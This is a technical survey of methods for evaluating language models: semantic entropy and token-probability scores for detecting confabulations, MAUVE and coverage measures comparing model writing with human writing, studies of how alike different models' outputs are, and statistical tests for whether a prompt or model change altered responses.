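*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compares measuring uncertainty over meanings with measuring it over tokens. The paper focuses on confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly gives KRAS G12D.

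They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, life sciences and school arithmetic. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropies. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against a reference answer.

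Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that, given one wrong answer and one right one, it was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy over token sequences reached 0.691. Two other methods scored about the same as token-sequence entropy. One showed the model its own sampled answers and used the probability it gave to the main answer being true (0.698). The other was a classifier trained on the model's internal state (0.687), which did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the standard one, so evaluators without access to token probabilities can use it with little loss in performance.

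### One answer or ten

The token-level entropy in that study also required several samples. A cheaper rival uses only the answer that greedy decoding returns. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, proposed its negative log-probability, which they call G-NLL:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\,\max_{t}\;p(t\mid x,y_1\dots y_{n-1})$$

If the chosen tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the score is −ln 0.684, or 0.38. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't average over tokens. The argument for it is partly statistical. In simulations with a vocabulary small enough to compute the true values, greedy decoding usually found a string whose probability was close to that of the most likely string, while entropy estimates from several samples remained noisy.

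On three question sets and six models, G-NLL averaged 0.721, against 0.707 for the best version of semantic entropy with ten samples. Its advantage came from short-phrase answers, in which nearly every token helps state the fact. When the models answered in full sentences, each approach scored higher in three of the six comparisons, and no score exceeded 0.65. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) likewise reports that a score computed only from token probabilities beat existing methods on free-form questions.

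A gap of 0.014 is small compared with the effect of the grading method. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) estimate that relying on a single model judge can add noise to an AUROC with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. When they averaged over several judges, a length-normalized semantic entropy ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 56% of tests and G-NLL in 38%. When they chose the grading method most favorable to each score, the figures were 67% and 69%. The team includes all three inventors of G-NLL. Answer length alone ranked in the top three in 31% of tests, and simple scores were often competitive on tasks other than question answering.

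Meaning-based scores have a much larger advantage where a long calculation leads to a short answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a one-billion-parameter model solve 250 GSM8K problems ten times each, then computed the entropy over only the final answers to each problem. This entropy predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average token log-probability of one solution. Its AUROC was 0.863 on a second sample of 150 problems.

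The same team also found that semantic entropy's success on artificial arithmetic problems was misleading. It scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but a rule that just counted the digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, so the entropy added no information beyond how hard the problem looked. On GSM8K, a comparable rule that counted the steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so the entropy did add information there.

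Pishehvar and colleagues wanted to know when to pass a question on to a model about 12 times as large. If compute is proportional to model size, sampling ten solutions from the small model and passing on 56% of the questions takes 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units, 39% more than sending every question to the large model. Cutting the samples to five left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.865, against 0.862 for ten in the same experiment) and made routing use less compute than always using the large model. With three samples, the AUROC fell to 0.791.

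Token probabilities can also be nearly useless. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes small models that gave each token of a wrong multiple-choice answer a probability above 0.999. In its example, the token entropy of the answer "D" was zero, but five samples came out as D, A, B, D and C. With a probability of 0.999 for "D", all five samples would almost certainly have been "D", so they must have come from different settings, such as a higher temperature or another prompt. The example therefore doesn't show that grouping by meaning made the difference.

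### Which answers count as the same

Semantic entropy depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested it on 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them with questions about images. Its average score was 0.610, lower than the 0.640 for plain token entropy computed from a single answer.

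They attribute this to the models that compare answers. A standard entailment model gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one was short and the other long (for example, "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital). An ordinary sentence encoder made the opposite mistake, for the reasons given in the last section. It gave answers that contradicted each other on the key fact an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

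Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder that reads the question together with the answer. They sampled one model's answers to a separate set of questions and had a judge mark each correct or incorrect. Training then pulled pairs of correct answers together and pushed apart correct and incorrect answers to the same question. When this encoder was used to group answers, semantic entropy rose to 0.726, and the best related method reached 0.759. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 seconds instead of 1.18. Using the encoder to give more weight to tokens that bear on the answer also improved token entropy, but only to 0.678.

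So measuring uncertainty over meanings worked better than measuring it over tokens in this test only when the responses were grouped well. Differences in grouping may explain part of the gap between the 0.610 here and the 0.790 in the *Nature* study, where Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment after finding that it agreed well with people. The models and most of the questions also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to grouping.

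Mutual entailment can put correct answers in different classes when some give more detail than others. "9 November 1989" entails "1989", but not the reverse. If three of the nine correct answers about the Berlin Wall had given the full date, the classes would have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues report such a false alarm for a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave the day and others only the year. Pishehvar and colleagues report a worse case, in which a small model asked for the capital of Australia named Canberra nearly every time but often added invented details, which pushed the entropy close to its maximum. They solved this by extracting the answer before grouping, which works only if there is a single answer to extract.

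### Long responses

Two 500-word biographies of the same person will rarely entail each other in full. A strict entailment test would therefore put each of ten biographies in its own class, giving a semantic entropy of 2.30 whether the person is famous or obscure.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking long texts into claims. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their career. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the method required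 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography of some 440 characters.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' embedding score, semantic isotropy, measures how evenly the embeddings of repeated responses spread in all directions, without using claims or entailment. The more the embeddings spread out, the higher the score and the less reliable the content is likely to be. Six to eight responses per prompt were about as informative as ten.

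The table shows how much of the variation in factual accuracy between topics each score explains (R²), for responses of about 500 words. LUQ is a slower method that uses entailment to check the claims in each response against the other responses. The last column gives the range over 13 encoders.

| Model and topics | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | LUQ | Semantic isotropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, biographies | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43–0.50 |
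| Llama 3.1, books | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, trivia | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, biographies | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.31–0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, trivia | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00–0.14 |

On biographies, isotropy was clearly the best measure with every encoder. It scored 20 responses in 1.8 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for LUQ. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe isotropy as robust to the choice of encoder, but the trivia results contradict this. For Llama 3.1, isotropy did worse than perplexity with five of the 13 encoders, and for GPT-4.1 Mini, it did worse than LUQ with ten.

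There is also no obvious way to pick the encoder in advance. The largest version of Qwen 3 was the best encoder on Llama's book summaries and the worst on its trivia topics. Nomic, the best on those trivia topics, gave a weak score until the researchers averaged its output over all tokens instead of taking the last token's. An evaluator would have to try several encoders on responses with known errors, which weakens the appeal of a method that needs no labels.

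The researchers partly attribute the weak results for GPT-4.1 Mini to its polished, uniform style, which keeps the embeddings close together even when the facts are wrong. But the same model's biographies gave good results, so style can't be the whole explanation. Isotropy also gives only one score per prompt, so it can't show which sentence is wrong.

### Repeated errors and harmless variety

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached 0.77 to 0.92, though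 these need labelled answers.

Token probabilities might help here, since a model could repeat a wrong answer while giving its tokens fairly low probabilities. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses a similar idea. It still groups answers by meaning, but it scores the groups with logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, to separate cases with the same semantic entropy. However, adding token probabilities to semantic entropy can help only slightly. When Pishehvar and colleagues did this, the AUROC for predicting which GSM8K mistakes the larger model would fix rose from 0.734 to 0.749.

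A score that ranks answers well doesn't give the probability that an answer is wrong. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) tested semantic entropy on models including GPT-5.2 and describes the method as strong for ranking but coarse as an estimate of probability. No family of methods was best at both ranking and estimating probability.

High semantic entropy can also mean that a prompt has many good answers. If someone asks a model ten times to name a cat and it gives ten different names, the semantic entropy is 2.30, but none of the answers is wrong.

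## How close is a model's writing to human writing, and what does it leave out?

Ten different names for a cat may be too many, too few or about right, depending on what names people would suggest. Evaluators can find out by comparing a large sample of a model's responses with a large sample of human writing.

A model may write things that people wouldn't, such as the same phrase over and over, or it may never write things that people would, such as a story with an unhappy ending. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error. A reader can spot a Type I error in a single response. Type II errors are harder to notice because every response in a set may be good while the set as a whole lacks something.

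KL divergence is a natural measure of both errors. Let P be the distribution of human writing and Q the model's output distribution. KL(Q‖P) is large if the model often produces texts that people rarely write, and KL(P‖Q) is large if people often write texts that the model rarely produces. But either can be infinite. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which at each step samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.95. One unusual place name can then give a human text zero probability, which makes KL(P‖Q) infinite however good the model is otherwise.

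### How MAUVE works

Pillutla and colleagues avoid the infinities by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The mixture gives some probability to everything that either people or the model can write, so both divergences from it are finite. Each value of λ then gives one point on a curve:

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\;\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

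The constant c, usually 5, sets the scale. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different.

Nobody knows the probability of every possible human text, so the software estimates the area from samples:

1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many model texts.
2. Turn every text into an embedding with the same encoder (GPT-2 Large in the original).
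3. Pool all the embeddings and run k-means on them, usually with 500 clusters.
4. Count what share of the human texts and what share of the model texts fall in each cluster. This gives two histograms over the same clusters.
5. Mix the histograms at many values of λ, plot the points and compute the area.

Suppose there are three clusters. The human texts are split 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 among them, and the model's texts are split 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the model never writes the kind of text in the third cluster.

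| λ | Mixture | KL(Q‖R) | KL(P‖R) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.140 | (0.77, 0.50) |
| 0.50 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.044 | (0.59, 0.80) |
| 0.75 | 0.425, 0.425, 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.009 | (0.44, 0.96) |

As λ approaches 0, the mixture approaches the model's histogram and the curve drops to (1, 0), because the model assigns no probability to a fifth of human writing. As λ approaches 1, the curve reaches (0.33, 1), then runs flat to the left edge of the graph. The area under the curve is about 0.75.

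If the model and the people swapped histograms, the model would write a kind of text that people never write. The curve would be mirrored, but the area would still be 0.75. The score therefore can't show which error a model makes, though the curve can. For the smallest version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, nucleus sampling produced slightly less text unlike human writing than plain sampling from the full distribution did, but it left out more of what people write. The two scores were almost identical (0.701 and 0.700).

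### Tests against human judges

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on GPT-2's continuations of web pages and stories, and on Grover's news articles, with 5,000 generations per setting. They compared it with several older measures, including the gap in perplexity between the model's text and human text, as scored by a fixed model. These are the results for the largest GPT-2 on web pages. A higher human score means readers found the text more natural.

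| How the text was produced | Perplexity gap (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.3 | 0.02 | – |
| Plain sampling | 19.3 | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.5 | 0.94 | 15.7 |
| Perplexity-matched nonsense | 0.05 | 0.06 | – |

Greedy decoding makes GPT-2 repeat itself endlessly, yet it scores better than plain sampling on the perplexity gap. The last row shows a deliberate attack on this metric. The researchers drew the first 15% of each text's tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chose every later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human prose. The resulting nonsense has by far the best perplexity gap in the table but scores near the bottom on MAUVE.

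For the human scores, 214 crowd workers read pairs of continuations and picked the one they preferred. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE's rank correlation with the workers' choices was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.81 for how interesting it was and 0.86 for how sensible it was. The perplexity gap's correlations were 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74. With so few systems, swapping two pairs of neighbors in the ranking is enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.95. With plain sampling, workers unexpectedly preferred the small GPT-2 to the medium one, and both MAUVE and the perplexity gap ranked the two models in the same order.

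The ranking hardly depended on the setup. Replacing GPT-2's embeddings with those of another model, RoBERTa, gave scores with a rank correlation of 0.993 with the originals, and using any number of clusters from 100 to 5,000 gave a correlation of at least 0.99. The scores did change, so a MAUVE of 0.9 from one setup isn't comparable with a 0.9 from another.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, accept that MAUVE agrees with people but dispute why. In theory MAUVE compares distributions over texts, but the software compares distributions over clusters, and these can be very different. The KL divergence between texts splits into two parts:

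$$\text{KL}_{\text{texts}}=\text{KL}_{\text{clusters}}+\text{KL}_{\text{texts within clusters}}$$

The software computes only the first part. The second part is never negative, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be far too low. Two collections with no sentence in common can get a perfect score if each cluster contains the same share of both.

The gap is also large in practice. For each of four GPT-2 models, Pimentel and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to its own texts with the estimates from the clusters, and found a negative correlation. A crude 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, tracked the actual probabilities well after training on just 5,000 texts.

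They then computed five divergences, including MAUVE's, once from clusters and once from 5-gram models, and compared the scores with the human ratings that Pillutla and colleagues had collected. Every divergence matched the ratings better when computed from clusters. MAUVE's complicated curve didn't help, since KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better over the same clusters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two KL divergences at λ = 0.5, which is 0.075 in the three-cluster example.

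So MAUVE is still useful for ranking systems, but its theoretical justification doesn't hold. Its usefulness comes from clustering the embeddings, so the score misses whatever the clusters miss. To find out what they miss, Pimentel and colleagues altered 2,500 human-written web texts and compared them with 2,500 unaltered ones. Shuffling the words or deleting common words like "that" and "so" raised the divergence sharply, and joining the first half of one text to the second half of another also had a noticeable effect. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, less than cutting texts to a third of their length. By all the cluster-based scores, human text without articles was closer to normal human text than the largest GPT-2's output was.

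Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to grammar may even help, because good models rarely make grammatical mistakes and the score can reflect coherence instead. It also means a developer could raise the score without improving the text. Both papers tested GPT-2 and models of its generation, whose rambling and repetition are easy to detect, so the results are weak evidence that clusters could distinguish between two current models.

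### Which human responses a model reaches

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) proposes checking human responses one by one to find what a model's writing leaves out, which a MAUVE score of 0.75 doesn't show.

They embed a reference set of human responses and a set of model responses of the same size. For each human response, they find the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbor, and they use the median of these distances as a radius. A model reaches a human response if at least one of its own responses lies within that radius. Two shares follow:

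$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{human responses reached}}{\text{all human responses}},\qquad \text{in-boundary rate}=\frac{\text{model responses near a human one}}{\text{all model responses}}$$

Low coverage indicates omissions, and a low in-boundary rate indicates text unlike human writing. In the paper's small example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its suggestions match all the human answers except the belt, so its coverage is 3/4. Only the lash is unlike any human answer, so two of the model's three suggestions are in-boundary, a rate of 2/3.

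Unlike MAUVE, coverage doesn't depend on proportions. A model that suggests a swing 1,999 times and a lasso once still reaches both.

No finite sample covers everything, so Yang and colleagues also measured how well a second group of people covered the first. The three tasks were listing uses for a rope, listing ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows average coverage.

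| Writers | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Second group of people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

Every model at both temperatures covered less of the human responses than the second group of people did, and larger models had no consistent advantage. When responses from several models were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less, and even the full pool, which was much larger than the human sample, stayed below the human level. Most of the responses the models missed were unusual ones, far from the bulk of the human responses. People also covered these less often, but the gap between models and people was larger there.

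The size of the shortfall depends on the radius, so no single percentage describes how much human variety the models capture. For the rope task, the models' coverage was below the human level at all three radii, at 40% of that level with the standard radius, 21% with a smaller one and 60% with a larger one.

To see what was missing from the fan fiction, Yang and colleagues compared 1,085 human passages that one model reached with 915 that it missed. The passages it reached were 30 percentage points more likely to name a character from the books and 20 points more likely to mention a familiar setting. The missed passages more often included characters from elsewhere and used sentence fragments. Some of this comes from the study's design, because the human texts were excerpts from a fan fiction website, while the models wrote complete short stories on request. The second group of human texts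 had the advantage of coming from the same site, so part of the gap in the last column may not reflect the models' range.

Two people and two language models also judged 600 pairs of neighboring responses. For the rope, they judged 77% of the pairs that counted as reached to be clearly similar, compared with 23% of the others. For fan fiction, they judged that only 32% of the reached pairs described clearly similar events, compared with 11% of the others. Neighboring stories often share a theme but have different plots, so coverage implies much less similarity for stories than for short answers.

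The human benchmark also combines responses from many people, while each model's responses all come from running that one model repeatedly on the same prompt. This is the right comparison for learning what would happen if a model replaced a crowd of writers, but it doesn't show that a model has a narrower range than any one person.

### Combining quality and variety in one ranking

Ranking models requires combining two numbers into one. MAUVE does this by taking an area. The coverage method keeps the numbers separate, which makes it easy to see how much a ranking depends on how someone combines them. These are the results for rope uses at temperature 1.0.

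| Writers | In-boundary rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.953 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.947 | 0.372 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.901 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.897 | 0.519 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.886 | 0.614 |
| Second group of people | 0.900 | 0.889 |

The two columns rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Averaging the two scores gives the same ranking as coverage alone, because coverage differs by up to 27 points between models and the in-boundary rate by only 7. Averaging each model's two ranks instead still puts Ministral first but drops Mistral Small from second place to joint last, and neither method is obviously wrong.

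Comparing models with the human row is more useful than any formula. People's in-boundary rate was 0.900, so the 0.953 for Qwen2.5 32B probably means that the model kept to the most common answers, and isn't a sign of better ones. Ministral is closest to the human row in both columns, so it is the closest overall however the columns are weighted.

The in-boundary rate is also a poor measure of quality, because a good use for a rope that no one in the reference group thought of would count against the model. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage on this task from 0.208 to 0.495 and lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.971 to 0.917. The lower rate alone is not enough to tell whether the new outliers were original or nonsensical.

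### Do different models give the same answers?

If pooling models adds little variety, their responses must be similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, sampling 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average cosine similarity between the model's own responses was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word.

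A cosine similarity means little without something to compare it with, as we saw with the encoders in section two. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe this as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline of paired responses that answered the same request with truly different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style. This doesn't account for all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

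The same critique covers the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and plotted the embeddings of the responses in two dimensions. The responses formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets (some responses offered several metaphors). Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Their labels support the worry about sameness better than the two clusters did, because they show that most responses share one idea.

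The missing piece was a human baseline, which *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* supplies for another set of prompts.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured how similar answers to the same prompt were. Average similarity was 0.657 for answers from different people, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. The fair comparison is between different people and different models, which gives a gap of 0.09, rather than the 0.20 between different people and a single model. The human figure is rough because only about three people answered each prompt, but models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested.

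Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, looked for the same effect in scientific ideas. They gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model ten times per paper for a new hypothesis that went beyond it. For the materials papers, the average similarity between hypotheses about the same paper was 0.72 within one model and 0.64 between providers. For the biology papers, it was 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology, so the encoder wasn't simply rating all scientific prose as similar. Models that wrote longer hypotheses repeated themselves more across attempts (a correlation of 0.74 on the materials papers), but length was only weakly related to how much a model resembled the others (0.32).

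The Vendi score estimates how many different items a set contains. For N responses, it equals N raised to the power of their semantic isotropy, so for ten responses it runs from 1 to 10. Ten hypotheses from one model about the same materials paper scored 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5, which is a more realistic maximum than 10. A researcher who consults ten models instead of one therefore gains some variety, but not much. Some similarity is unavoidable, because any sensible extension of a paper has to share its subject. The experiment had no human group, so whether ten scientists would do better is unknown.

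One likely cause of the sameness is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. They then asked OLMo 2, at each stage of its training, to choose among a few options with given probabilities. The share of probability it misplaced rose from 0.24 in the raw model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of assistant training.

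But when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole distribution in a single response, the error was only 0.03. Choosing from a short list is much simpler than writing a story, but the result suggests that a model may be able to produce alternatives that rarely appear in repeated sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, as measured by embeddings.

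### When word counts and embeddings disagree

So far, human writing has measured as more varied than model writing, but the result depends on how an evaluator defines variety. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) followed 412 scientists, bloggers and journalists, each over at least five years. For each of their 6,086 documents, three models wrote a counterpart with the same topic keywords and target length.

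The researchers represented each document in three ways: an embedding from a small sentence encoder, 20 scores for personality, sentiment and style, and TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those rare in the collection. They averaged each author's documents for each year, measured the distance from one year's average to the next, and added up the distances to get the author's total drift. The table shows how many human authors drifted more than the model that imitated them.

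| Model | By word counts | By embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 33% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 75% |

The models' writing usually changed more from year to year than the people's when measured by word counts, but the people's writing changed much more when measured by embeddings. The 20 scores matched the embedding result, with 76% to 97% of the people drifting more than the models.

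The word counts and the embeddings can both be right because word counts measure wording and embeddings measure mainly meaning. A model might praise "a charming bistro with attentive staff" one year and "a delightful eatery with friendly service" the next. The word counts change a lot, but the embedding barely changes because the meaning is nearly the same. A blogger might describe a party and, two years later, a funeral in the same plain vocabulary, which changes the word counts less and the embedding more. Cao and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way, suggesting that models vary their wording but stay within a narrow range of meaning.

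The comparison is uneven, however, because people's lives change over five years, while the models stayed the same and wrote each document without access to the others. The models' writing could drift only through changes in topic and chance. Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the models summaries of what they had written in earlier years. The share of people who drifted more than the models stayed about the same when measured by embeddings (77% to 86%), but fell to between 10% and 31% when measured by word counts. With the summaries, the models' vocabulary changed even more, but the content of their writing still changed less than most people's.

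## Did a change to the prompt or the model change what it says?

Developers often edit prompts or replace models and want to know whether the responses changed as a result. An intervention is a deliberate change of this kind. Measuring its effect is like comparing human and model writing, except that models write both sets of responses, one before the intervention and one after.

### One response from each side

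Comparing one answer from each prompt can't reliably show whether the change in prompt affected the model's advice. If someone asks the model that advises lending money to a brother 70% of the time, then adds "Act as an accountant" to the prompt and asks again, the two answers will give opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even if the added words have no effect. If the added words cut the share of answers that advise lending from 70% to 40%, the two answers will still agree 46% of the time.

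Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) reduces the variation between runs, but it can hide the model's usual advice, as it did with the brother, and it isn't fully repeatable. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven versions in 30 runs. For a small Llama model on a local machine, it was 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run of either model gave a new text.

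Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how a model's output can vary without any random draw. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can change that order. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text follows from that token. Changes in batch size can't be the whole explanation, since Nicholson's Llama model ran with a batch size of one and its output still varied.

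### Testing two sets of responses

To detect a change, researchers can sample many responses from each version of the prompt or model and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same output distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

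A permutation test computes the p-value by shuffling. Suppose 14 of 20 answers recommend lending before the change and 18 of 20 do afterwards. If the change had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the evaluator pools the 40 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 20, and records the difference in how many recommend lending. The groups differ by at least four answers in about 24% of the splits, so the p-value is 0.24 and the rise of 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

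The 20 points are the effect size, which measures how much changed. Power is the probability that the test detects a change that is really there, and it depends on both the effect size and the number of responses. For a change in a share from p to q, the usual approximation for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is

$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

responses on each side. Detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes about 60. A rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250. A non-significant result from a small sample therefore says little, while a huge sample can make a trivial change significant.

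### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Counting works when the evaluator knows which label matters. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for when nobody does. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis, and it needs only sampled responses and an encoder:

1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
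2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original responses. This collection, P₀, shows how much the responses vary anyway.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair with one response from each side. Call this collection P₁.
4. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the effect size.
5. Pool the 2k responses, split them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this B times.

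The p-value is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one}}{1+B}$$

Adding one to the top and bottom keeps the p-value from ever being exactly zero.

Suppose the original prompt gives three answers in favor of lending and the accountant prompt gives three refusals. Any two answers with the same advice have a similarity of about 0.9, and any two with opposite advice about 0.5. The similarities must be grouped into ranges for the divergence to be meaningful, because two lists of decimals rarely share an exact value. Two ranges, "high" and "low", are enough here. Six responses have only 20 possible splits, so we can check every split instead of shuffling at random.

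| First group | Number of splits | High similarities within it | High similarities across groups | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three "lend" (the observed split) | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 0.69 |
| Three "refuse" | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 0.69 |
| Two of one and one of the other | 18 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 0.007 |

The observed divergence is ln 2, the highest possible value. But two of the 20 splits reach it, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three responses per side therefore can't give a significant result, even when the advice reverses completely. Four per side would be enough, because there are 70 splits and the same reversal would give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.03.

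The 2025 version of the test shuffles responses rather than similarities because each response contributes to several similarities, so the similarities aren't independent. The first version, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), mistakenly treated them as independent and shuffled them. In the example, there are 12 similarities, three high and nine low, and only one of the 220 ways to pick three of them picks all the high ones. Shuffling similarities would therefore give a p-value of 0.005 from the same six responses.

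The newer version can still miss some changes because it doesn't use the similarities among the new responses. Suppose a model recommends lending half the time and, after a change to the prompt, every time. About half of the pairs of old responses agree, and so do half of the pairs that match an old response with a new one. P₀ and P₁ are then nearly identical, so no number of samples will reveal the change, although counting how often the model recommends lending would.

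In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which tests how much each word of a prompt matters, the same three researchers use the energy distance instead. With d for the distance between two embeddings and bars for averages, it is

$$E = 2\,\bar d(\text{old},\text{new})-\bar d(\text{old},\text{old})-\bar d(\text{new},\text{new})$$

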